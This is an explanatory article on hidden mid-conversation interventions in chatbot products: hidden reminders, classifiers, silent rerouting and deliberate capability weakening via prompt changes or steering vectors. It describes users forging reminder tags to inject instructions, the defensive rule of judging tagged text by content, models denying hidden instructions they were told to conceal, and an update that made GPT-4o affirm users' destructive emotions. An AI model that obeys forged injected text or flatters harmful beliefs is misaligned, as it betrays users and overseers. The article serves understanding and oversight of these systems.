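# Invisible mid-conversation interventions in chatbot products

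## Where a chatbot product can act on a conversation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. The software controls what text goes into the model, which of several models receives it, and how much of the output the user sees. During a conversation, the software can also add instructions the user never sees, pass a message to a different model, make the model less effective, cut an answer off, remove an answer already on screen, or close the chat.

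When a chatbot does something odd, the cause may be the model itself, the standing instructions the company gave it before the conversation began, or something the product did partway through. In each case the user sees a reply in the chat window, and a screenshot of that reply isn't enough to identify the cause.

### The model and the product

The *underlying model* is the trained network alone. The *product* is the app or website that people use, which combines the model with instructions, filters, routers and an interface. A product can perform very differently from its underlying model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one set of trained weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters. On cybersecurity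 tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, because the filters pass those tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's cybersecurity scores therefore don't measure its underlying model.

Developers can skip the app and reach a model through the *API*, an interface for other people's programs. The standing instructions that Anthropic writes for Claude's apps do not carry over to the API, but filters still run there, so developers don't quite get the bare model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, covers what to do when a filter stops an answer partway. When Fable 5's filters fire in the app, the request automatically goes to an Opus model and the user gets a notice. In the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has set up a fallback.

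Companies may run their own tests on yet another setup. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports disallowed-content scores for the model without its system-level safeguards. This is a sensible way to test a model, but the scores are a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user will see.

### From the send button to the reply

Suppose a user has spent a long evening working on a novel with a chatbot, whose replies have been long and friendly. The user asks for help with a sad scene and presses send.

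The product now puts together the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The *system prompt*, the company's standing instructions, comes first. Every conversation in Claude's apps starts with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses with web search on, so outsiders know only part of the standing instructions. The evening's earlier messages follow, perhaps with notes from other chats, files or search results, and the new message comes last.

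The user's own words can be a small share of the context. In Anthropic's illustration of the context of its coding tool, Claude Code, a request of 45 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) follows two files of 320 and 1,800 tokens, which the tool loads without displaying. The files are harmless, since they hold the user's preferences and the project's conventions, but they show how little of a context the screen may display.

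While it prepares the context, the product can make a *hidden insertion*, which is text added during the conversation that the model reads and the user does not see. One kind is Claude's *reminders*, extra instructions that Anthropic may send when a filter fires or another condition is met. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces another kind, the safety summary, a short factual note that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses it only in rare, high-risk situations, for now those involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI's post does not mention notifying the user. If the novelist wrote in despair in a different chat last week, a note about that could affect how the chatbot treats tonight's sad scene.

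A *classifier*, a separate automatic filter that sorts messages or answers into categories such as harmless and risky, may also examine the message at this stage. In the design described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the user's message goes to the chatbot's model and the classifier at the same time, and the surrounding software uses the classifier's label to decide whether to interrupt. Classifiers can check more than the latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers on Claude's Fable models check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. A toxicology article that the novelist attached for a poisoning plot could trigger a block on a message that has nothing to do with poison.

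The product then chooses a model to answer the message. In the GPT-5 design of August 2025, as OpenAI described it, a router chose among models, and a smaller "mini" version handled the remaining messages once a user reached a usage limit. *Rerouting* means answering a message with a different model from the one the user chose, and OpenAI has done this for emotional conversations. In Claude's apps, a classifier can block a Fable model even after it has begun to answer, and the product then runs the request again on an Opus model.

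The model now writes its answer, and the product sends it to the screen piece by piece. This is *streaming*, and it makes filtering harder. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the options. A filter that waits for the complete answer can judge all of it, but the user has to wait too. Rerunning an ordinary filter as the text grows catches problems sooner but processes the same words repeatedly. The paper proposes a monitor that reads each token as it appears and can stop the answer midway. Qwen3Guard's streaming version works similarly, labeling every token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor activity inside the model and can halt an unsafe answer during generation. Filters that run during generation judge unfinished text, and a fictional murder scene may well look worse halfway through than at the end.

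An answer can stop early or never start for several reasons, which Anthropic's API distinguishes. If a classifier intervenes, the API returns the stop reason "refusal". If a request fails an input check, the API returns an error code. If the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. People using an app don't see these codes. Such codes also wouldn't reveal *silent weakening*, where the product makes the chosen model less effective on certain requests but still lets it answer.

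The product can still act after text appears on the screen. Anthropic charges for the part of an answer that streamed before a block, so some blocks evidently arrive after the user has begun to read. A *retraction* removes or replaces text the user has already seen; DeepSeek's chatbot is the best-known case. Finally, the product can close the chat to new messages, which is a *conversation ending*.

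### Two meanings of "invisible"

An intervention can be invisible because the company never published the policy behind it, or because the product doesn't tell the user when it applies the policy. Arguments about hidden interventions often go wrong by confusing the two.

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case. At its release in June 2026, it gave deliberately weakened help with some work on advanced AI systems. Anthropic originally wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", wording that Willison (2026) preserved on his blog. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this sentence appeared in a public 319-page system card. Users could therefore read about the policy, but they could not tell whether it had affected their own answers. After an outcry, Goldman reports, Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible.

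| | The product tells the user | The product does not tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The company has published the policy** | Claude Fable 5.2 passes a risky request to an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer | Claude Fable 5, at its release, weakens its help with advanced AI development |
| **The company has not published the policy** | Claude Fable 5.1 closes a chat in plain view, under rules absent from its published system prompt | ChatGPT, in September 2025, moves ordinary emotional messages to another model |

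The lower row needs some qualification. OpenAI had announced routing for "acute distress" on September 2, 2025, as *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* records, but the routing users discovered on September 27 was broader. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics" and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked. An answer on request is better than nothing, but users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask. It also isn't a *notice*, a message telling the user that an intervention has happened in this conversation.

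The evidence for the closed chat example is weaker. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5's published prompt mentioned a tool for ending conversations and Fable 5.1's did not. When asked about the tool, Fable 5.1 gave detailed rules for its use and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions. That answer may be accurate, or it may be a *confabulation*, a fluent but invented account. The tool's existence was public in any case.

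When someone investigates a single chat, a published policy establishes that the product could have acted on it, and a notice is direct evidence that it did. If the company has published nothing, the investigator can conclude very little from that, because the September 2025 router was running before OpenAI had described its full scope.

### Why a chatbot might turn cold

The novelist gets a reply of three clipped sentences, with none of the evening's warmth, that ends with a suggestion to talk to someone. No notice accompanies it. Users of Claude have reported similar changes. *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, relays complaints that Claude turned critical late in long chats, after reminders had appeared in the displayed record of its thinking. Such reports give good reason to suspect that the reminders caused the change, but they don't establish it, because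 they include no comparison with equally long chats in which no reminder appeared.

A chatbot's standing instructions alone could cause its replies to change partway through a conversation. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (November 2026) includes the advice that, if a conversation feels risky or off, "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer". It also directs the model to stay alert to mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. A model that follows these instructions may turn brief and careful at the eightieth message because of something in that message, even though the instructions were there from the start and the product did nothing new.

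Six other explanations compete with that one:

- A reminder. The product added text to the novelist's message, and the model followed it.
- Rerouting. A different model wrote the reply. A safety router could have reacted to the sad scene, or the novelist could have used up an allowance and dropped to a smaller model, which has nothing to do with the scene.
- A model update. The company changed the model or its system prompt. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a rule about keeping responses brief, as Willison noticed, and a user who moved from Fable 5 might have taken the result for coldness. An update would affect many people's chats at about the same time.
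- A fault. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user relates that customer support blamed safety routing for a chatbot's restricted behavior. The user suspected a bug that the company hadn't noticed. Nothing visible in the chat could have shown which of them was right.
- Chance. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same context can produce a warm reply once and a cool one the next time. OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with the model that had originally answered them, GPT-5.5, regenerating only the last reply. The rates of disallowed content in the replay differed from the original rates by a median factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with noise. Those are rates over many conversations, and a single reply can vary a great deal more.
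- Ordinary drift. Instructions can lose their hold as the context grows. Chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic listed "weak constraint carryover across long sessions" among its weaknesses.

The lateness of the change is weaker evidence of its cause than it seems, because most of the possible causes are more likely late in a conversation. Drift builds up with length, and Anthropic has a reminder specifically for long conversations. Users tend to reach usage limits late in an evening, and a long chat gives a classifier more text to react to, including requests from hours before. Only chance and a companywide update are no more likely at the eightieth message than at an earlier one, though even a small chance of a cold reply adds up over eighty messages.

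Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) states that the long-conversation reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions. The reminder therefore tends to arrive just when drift does, which is another reason the two are hard to separate. The evening's warmth may even have been the drift, and the cold reply a return to the manner specified in the model's instructions all along.

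## Text added to the conversation that the user does not see

A reminder is one possible cause of the novelist's cold reply. Anthropic has published some details of how its reminders work. The dated system prompts on its website give the reminders' names, some of their triggers, and instructions for how Claude should treat them, but they don't include the reminders' wording.

### How a reminder reaches the model

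A classifier or some other condition triggers the added text. A classifier responds to content, so a sad scene in a story could set it off in the first message or the eightieth. The only other condition identifiable from Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 is the length of the conversation. A long writing session would meet that condition even if every scene were cheerful.

The product then attaches the reminder to the message. Anthropic describes the position of only the long-conversation reminder. It goes at the end of the person's message, inside *tags* (labels in angle brackets that mark where text begins and ends). If the novelist typed forty words and the reminder ran to four hundred, Anthropic would have written most of the message that Claude received.

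A chat model reads the conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the user's turns and its own. The reminder is inside the user's turn, so the novelist's request and Anthropic's instructions reach the model as a single message. The model can tell them apart only by the tags and the wording. If Claude thanked the novelist for instructions the novelist never gave, that would be a good clue that the product had added some.

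The app shows the message as the novelist typed it, with Claude's reply underneath, so from this point on the novelist sees a different transcript from the one the model receives.

The added text may not change the reply. Anthropic tells Claude to act on the long-conversation reminder if it is relevant and to "continue normally" if it isn't. To blame a reminder for a reply, someone therefore has to show that the product attached one and that the reply would have been different without it.

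### The six named reminders

In the January 2026 version of the Opus 4.5 prompt, Anthropic lists `image_reminder`, `cyber_warning`, `system_warning`, `ethics_reminder`, `ip_reminder` and `long_conversation_reminder`. Most of the names suggest a subject ("ip" presumably stands for intellectual property), but a "system warning" could be about almost anything. Anthropic gives a purpose only for the long-conversation reminder and gives no thresholds for any of them. If the novelist attached a toxicology article for a poisoning plot, nobody could tell from the prompt whether to expect an ethics reminder, a system warning or no reminder.

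The names are in the system prompt, so Claude reads them before the user's first message. If a user asks about hidden instructions and Claude mentions an ethics reminder, it may just be repeating the list. An answer that quotes a reminder's instructions is better evidence that one was added, because the published prompt doesn't contain them, though a model can also invent wording.

Anthropic also promises in the prompt that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks Claude to act against its values. If Anthropic keeps to this, a reminder could explain why Claude became stricter partway through a chat, but probably not why it became more permissive. If Claude refused to write a torture scene at nine o'clock and agreed at ten, drift or chance would be a more likely cause than a reminder.

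The promise is there because users can forge reminders by typing tags at the end of a message and filling them with text that claims to come from Anthropic. Real reminders arrive in the same place, so Claude can't identify the sender by position. Anthropic instead has Claude judge by content, and treat tagged text in a user's message with caution if it encourages Claude to act against its values.

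This defense does little against forged instructions for Claude to be *more* careful. These pose little danger to the public, but they could mislead an investigator. A user who wanted to show that Claude treats people coldly could paste in a stern reminder, get a stern reply and publish a screenshot of the reply alone. An investigator with the full conversation can at least check what the user typed.

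### A year of published prompts

Anthropic keeps old versions of its prompts online, so an investigator can look up the one in use on the day of a disputed chat. Willison's public collection makes this easier by showing what changed between versions.

The November 24, 2025 version of the Opus 4.5 prompt listed only five reminders. In a separate passage on long conversations, Anthropic wrote that Claude "may forget its instructions" and that a set of reminders might therefore appear. In the January 18, 2026 version, Anthropic added the long-conversation reminder to the list and replaced the remark about forgetting with a statement that the reminder helps Claude remember. The reminder existed before it was added to the list. In both versions, Anthropic puts it at the end of the person's message and gives Claude the same instructions for responding to it.

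The six names then stayed the same in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and in the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5.

| Prompt | Long-conversation reminder | When Claude should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message | Standing rule against reproducing song lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | In a passage of its own, after five named reminders | If the text encourages Claude to act against its values | No |
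| Opus 4.5, January 18, 2026 | One of six | The same | No |
| Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | One of six | In general, and especially if the text encourages Claude to act against its values | No |
| Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | One of six | The same as Fable 5 | Yes |
| Opus 5, November 9, 2026 | One of six | The same as Fable 5 | No |

The only change to the caution is the added word "especially", which makes it broader. Claude should now be wary of tagged text in a user's message even when the text asks for nothing objectionable. Genuine reminders also arrive in this form, so the change could make Claude slightly less inclined to follow them. Nobody has published a test of whether it does.

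The Opus 5 prompt is good evidence that reminders were still policy for that model in November 2026. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It publishes a separate prompt for each model and the list may differ between them, so anyone looking into a chat with one of the newer models would need to check that model's own page. The list could also differ in chats that use an unpublished prompt.

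### The long-conversation reminder

Users began posting about this reminder in late summer 2025, some months before Anthropic described it in the Opus 4.5 prompt. They found it in Claude's displayed thinking or got Claude to repeat it. The text they circulated told Claude not to open with praise, to avoid emojis and acted-out gestures, and to assess the user's theories critically instead of agreeing with them. It also told Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and to raise any concerns openly.

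Much of this overlaps with standing instructions Anthropic has published. The Opus 4.5 prompt restricts emojis and gestures between asterisks, and includes a passage on mania, psychosis and dissociation. The overlap fits Anthropic's account of the reminder as a memory aid, and it makes the users' version of the text more believable. It also makes the reminder's effect harder to isolate, because a chatbot that suddenly stops using emojis and starts asking about the user's sleep could be following either set of instructions.

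There is a reasonable case for such a reminder. A user who is losing touch with reality may spend hours getting a chatbot to agree with a delusion, and a model that has drifted into agreement is least likely to produce an objection when one would help most. The complaints came from people who did not see themselves as losing touch with reality, and some of them objected to hints that they might be unwell. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 prompt includes the sentence "Reasonable disagreements between the person and Claude should not be considered detachment from reality", which addresses one way Claude could misjudge such people.

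The reminder instructed the model to stop praising and start criticizing, so it probably changed the tone of the replies to some degree. But the users' reports can't show how often this happened or how large the change was.

People whose long chats went well had no reason to write about them, so the complaints don't show what share of long chats went wrong. Once the text was circulating, users also knew what to look for, and a reply they would have ignored in July could seem like an effect of the text in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that August, so some of the people who noticed a colder Claude may have been talking to a new model.

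A reminder that appears in Claude's displayed thinking is much stronger evidence of added text than a change of tone alone, particularly if Claude then discusses how to apply it. But there is still no chat without a reminder to compare it with, as with the complaints in UX Magazine.

### Copyright and ethics insertions

Hidden text on these two subjects predates the published list of reminders. In 2024, users who got Claude to repeat its input posted two passages they hadn't written. One told Claude to answer ethically, leave out sexual content and not mention the instruction. The other told Claude to take care not to reproduce copyrighted material, such as song lyrics and sections of books, though it could summarize or quote from a document the user supplied. Some reports concerned the API, which suggests the insertions weren't confined to Anthropic's own apps.

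When many users report the same hidden text, that is evidence that it was really inserted, because a model that makes up hidden instructions will usually word them differently in each chat. This evidence was strongest before the passages spread online. After that, a user could unintentionally lead Claude toward the familiar wording, and later models may have learned it from web pages in their training data.

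The ethics passage also shows why a model's denial that it received an instruction is weak evidence. If the product told Claude not to mention the instruction, Claude might deny receiving it in order to comply.

Anthropic's later list includes ethics and intellectual property reminders, which broadly supports what users reported in 2024. It doesn't confirm the wording they posted or show that Anthropic still uses it. The ethics reminder came up again in a 2026 investigation of Claude Opus 4.7.

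Claude Fable 5.1 has both a reminder and a standing rule about copyright, which makes it the easiest subject on which to compare the two. The `ip_reminder` is added only when something triggers it, and its wording is unpublished. The standing rule is in the public Fable 5.1 prompt and applies from the first message. It forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. The ban also covers a chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, not on what the user says. Willison noticed that the rule appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence.

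Suppose the novelist asks for a verse of a 1970s song to open a chapter, and Claude declines. In a Fable 5.1 chat, the standing rule is enough to explain the refusal, though Claude may also have received a reminder. In a Fable 5 chat from the summer of 2026, the published prompt contains no such rule, so the cause might be an `ip_reminder`, the model's training, or an unpublished part of the instructions, such as the part that seems to hold the rules for ending chats. The same is true of an Opus 5 chat in November 2026, since Anthropic hadn't put the lyrics rule in that model's published prompt.

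The Fable 5.1 rule can also cause a change partway through a chat that looks very much like an intervention. Once Claude has declined a request for lyrics, it has to keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" for the rest of the conversation. If the novelist then asks for a single line, or for help finishing a half-remembered one, Claude will refuse that too. To the novelist, it may seem that the product flagged the first request and is now applying stricter rules to the whole chat. Anthropic has a similar rule about child safety, which requires Claude to treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution after one refusal. In both cases the product needn't have added anything, because the instruction was there from the start and Claude can see its own earlier refusal in the context.

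### Insertions at other companies

Most of what outsiders know about reminders concerns Claude, largely because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. The lack of a similar list for another chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it has no reminders. ChatGPT's safety summaries are also hidden insertions, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to announce them.

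An older example comes from image generation, where the product replaces the user's request instead of adding to it. When OpenAI brought its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, the chatbot's language model expanded a short request into a longer description for the image model to use. OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture, which gave developers direct evidence of the change and let them compare the new prompt with the original.

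In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, including racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Many users concluded that Gemini was adding words about diversity to their requests. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. That explanation fits both rewritten prompts and a change to the model itself, and users can't tell from the pictures which Google used.

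### Insertions that last one turn

According to the published prompts, Claude's reminders appear inside the user's message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how a developer's program can instead add text in a separate system message partway through a conversation. This message carries the developer's authority, so Claude follows it over the user's message if the two conflict. It also overrides the system prompt at the start of the conversation.

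The main reason to add instructions late is cost. A developer's program resends the entire conversation with each request, and Anthropic's servers can reuse their work on the earlier part only if that part hasn't changed. Editing the system prompt changes the beginning, so the servers must process everything again. Adding a message at the end leaves the stored work intact. Chat apps presumably face the same costs, which may be partly why Claude's reminders go at the end of a message.

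Developers can also make a system message temporary by marking it to clear at the next user message. Claude receives the text while it writes its reply. Once the user sends that next message, the text remains in the program's record of the conversation, but Claude no longer receives it. Anthropic released a test version of this feature on September 1, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

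In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for a short status update on a database migration, and the developer adds a temporary message saying that the reader is on call and the reply should stay under 50 words. Suppose the user then asks why the update was so brief. Claude can still see the original request and its own reply, but not the temporary message. It could sincerely answer that it had no special instruction. It might also explain that the user had asked for something short, which is true but only part of the reason.

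The text can disappear even sooner when Claude uses tools, for instance to read files. The results come back to Claude as a user message, which clears a temporary instruction. Developers who want to keep the instruction have to add it again after each result, so a hidden message may be added and removed several times while the user waits for a single answer.

All of this weakens the common test of asking a chatbot, after an odd reply, whether it received hidden instructions. Claude would answer "no" whether or not it had received a temporary message. The developer's records are much more reliable. Anthropic requires programs to keep sending cleared messages unchanged, and on its newest models, altering one also invalidates the reasoning that Claude saved afterward. Whoever runs the app should therefore have a complete copy.

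Anthropic documents temporary messages for developers, but nobody has established that it uses them in Claude's own apps. There is weak evidence that the long-conversation reminder doesn't depend on them. Opus 5 can receive separate system messages partway through a conversation, yet in that model's November 2026 prompt Anthropic still describes the reminder as appended to the person's message. The evidence is weak because Anthropic may have left an old sentence in place.

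A reminder in the user's message could also be temporary. The product rebuilds the context for every reply, so it could leave out a reminder from the previous turn, though this would require some reprocessing. The published prompts don't specify whether old reminders stay in the conversation. Claude should be able to find a reminder several messages later if it is still there, but otherwise will be as unaware of it as the user is.

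Anthropic advises developers who insert text to state a fact, such as how much of a budget remains, and let Claude act on it. A command to ignore what the user said is less effective, because Anthropic has trained Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user. Someone searching a transcript for suspicious commands could easily miss a factual note that did more to shape the reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may also ignore a genuine system message that comes right after a tool's result, because Anthropic has trained them to distrust instructions that arrive that way.

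A system message doesn't need to contain text. Developers can use one to withdraw a tool partway through a conversation or, in another test version, to change the model's effort level, which controls how much work it puts into its answers. If they lower it, the user may notice less thorough replies, but Claude has no added instruction to quote.

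## Changing or weakening the model without telling the user

Besides inserting hidden text for the chosen model to read, a product can send the user's message to a different model or make the chosen model less useful for certain tasks. In September 2025, OpenAI was sending some emotional ChatGPT messages to models the users hadn't picked. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its help with building advanced AI systems. Both companies partly changed course after users objected.

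### OpenAI's safety router

OpenAI introduced the router after months of problems with GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown attached to. According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o so agreeable that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 arrived in August, users complained that it was less emotional, and some said they had lost a boyfriend or girlfriend. OpenAI then let people return to GPT-4o. The company was also facing lawsuits over the suicide of a teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly offered to help with a suicide note, according to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*. The router let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while sending some of the messages that concerned it most to other models.

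In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley wrote that ChatGPT might switch partway through a chat to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle sensitive subjects "with extra care". Turley compared this to how ChatGPT already sent questions that needed more thought to a reasoning model.

The official trigger was "sensitive and emotional topics", and heise online pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how sensitive a topic had to be. Users' tests suggested a low threshold. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a model labeled `gpt-5-chat-safety`, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Users also found a second label, `gpt-5-a-t-mini`, on replies to messages that might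 have been asking for something illegal, a category that Turley's statement didn't mention. These tests are decent evidence of what could cause a switch, but they can't establish how often ordinary conversations caused one, because the testers chose messages they thought might trigger a switch.

Turley also wrote that routing happened "on a per-message basis" and that each switch was temporary, without explaining why OpenAI had designed it that way. One likely reason is that it's easy to do, since the product rebuilds the context for every message anyway and can send it to any model. Routing each message separately also limits the effect of a false alarm. If the novelist's sad scene triggers a switch and the next request is about chapter titles, GPT-4o can answer that request.

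A switch is harder to recognize from tone because each model receives the other's earlier replies as if it had written them. The replacement model may imitate the warmth of GPT-4o's replies. When GPT-4o returns, it may imitate the replacement's careful reply and stay careful for a while. A run of five cold messages could therefore come from a single rerouted reply.

### What ChatGPT users could see

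The model menu didn't change when the router switched models. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that people couldn't turn the router off and had no clear sign of when it had acted. One subscriber complained that the menu was now "basically UI theater".

Turley promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But the router chooses a model separately for each message, including that question. If a user gets a strange reply from `gpt-5-chat-safety` and asks about it, the question may go to GPT-4o, which could correctly answer that GPT-4o is active. The opposite mistake is also possible, because questions about the chatbot itself could trigger rerouting. Turley didn't specify whether ChatGPT would report the model used for the current message or the previous one.

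At least some users also saw a written note. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes replies labeled "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The user reported that this tended to happen after emotionally intense or symbolic writing, and the replies became more filtered and less spontaneous.

Such a note is strong evidence that a different model answered, but it doesn't give the reason for the switch. One user's post can't show how reliably the note appeared, so its absence from a screenshot is only weak evidence that GPT-4o wrote the reply.

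### Routing in ChatGPT since 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and the updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reports that OpenAI also announced it would send flagged parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, the quick version of GPT-5. ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active only if they asked.

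These changes matter to anyone trying to reproduce an old conversation. A GPT-4o user who sent the same sad message in September and late October might have gotten replies from two different replacement models. A user who had chosen the default model might have noticed a change in October even without being rerouted.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* defines such conversations fairly broadly, to include psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachment to the model. OpenAI uses these categories to train and test its models, and they aren't necessarily the router's triggers. But a concern about attachment would help explain why questions about the chatbot's persona led to a switch.

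It is unclear how ChatGPT routes sensitive messages in late 2026. OpenAI has released several generations of models since the router appeared, and its 2025 statements don't mention any of them, so the old triggers and replacement models may no longer apply.

Users still report that they can't tell which model is answering. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a 2026 forum post, a subscriber said every message had gone to an older model for two weeks. Customer support escalated the case but didn't explain it, and the subscriber couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug or a test. In *Three possible bugs*, a user selected a Pro model and seemed to get GPT-5.5 mini. Neither report resembles the 2025 router, which switched only some messages. A switch that affects every message for two weeks is more likely to come from a fault or a restriction on the account. OpenAI hasn't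 confirmed either report.

### Coding requests that OpenAI sent to an older model

OpenAI used rerouting again in February 2026, in its coding tool, Codex. The company had just added GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy on dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less skilled at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate work. Someone who wants to fix a security hole may start with the same request as someone who wants to exploit it.

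ChatGPT's router judged each message, but the Codex checks mostly applied to whole accounts, so a flagged programmer may have received GPT-5.2 even for a request to change the color of a button. If that programmer had tested for rerouting by comparing risky requests with harmless ones, the answers would have looked equally weak, and the programmer would have wrongly concluded that no rerouting had happened. OpenAI planned to change the account-level checks. In the meantime, people with flagged accounts could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity.

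The rerouting began before most users could get a notice of it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the safeguards might affect people doing security work. At the time of *Cyber Safety*, only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a message when it rerouted a request. OpenAI promised to add the message to the other versions within days. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* passed on a similar promise from the company.

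*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a programmer noticed a change in Codex before seeing any notification. They had been using it since the morning of February 12, and in the afternoon it became much slower and had a "very different feeling". They turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. The same thing happened later, after they had verified their identity, and they recognized it quickly.

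The log is good evidence of a switch, though the programmer was only guessing that the cybersecurity checks had caused it. Slowness alone would have been weak evidence. Another user in the forum thread about the launch complained that GPT-5.3-Codex was about three times slower than its predecessor, so a slow reply could easily have come from the right model.

OpenAI treats API developers differently. If their traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily revoke their access to the model. Their requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`, so they won't mistake the result for the model's best effort. OpenAI still describes this error in its documentation for newer models.

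### The safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its launch post listed three areas in which classifiers would pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and estimated that it would happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

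Anthropic left a fourth area out of the launch post and described it only in Section 1.5 of the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, preserves the original text. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that prepare text and feed it to a model during the first and largest stage of its training;
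- distributed training infrastructure, which divides that training among many chips;
- the design of the chips themselves.

Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards of their own.

In this fourth area, Fable 5 would keep answering rather than Opus 4.8 taking over, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective. Anthropic's examples of how it might do this were modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a light form of extra training. It didn't specify which of these it used.

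### Three ways to weaken a model

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 how to divide a training run among 10,000 chips so that few of them sit idle.

*Prompt modification* changes the text the model reads but not the model itself. The product could add an instruction to keep the answer general, or remove some of the technical details from the engineer's question. Any added instruction is a hidden insertion, so the model might accidentally quote or mention it.

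A *steering vector* changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer uses. To make a steering vector, researchers could record these lists while the model gives expert answers and again while it gives superficial ones. They then average each set and subtract the expert average from the superficial one. The result, *v*, is a list of numbers that represents roughly the difference between the two kinds of answer. When the engineer's question arrives, the software adds a multiple of *v* to the activations:

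*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list, *h′* is the altered one, and *α* sets the strength of the push. The answer hardly changes if *α* is too small, and the model may write nonsense if it's too large, so the person who sets it has to find a value at which the answers are worse but still coherent.

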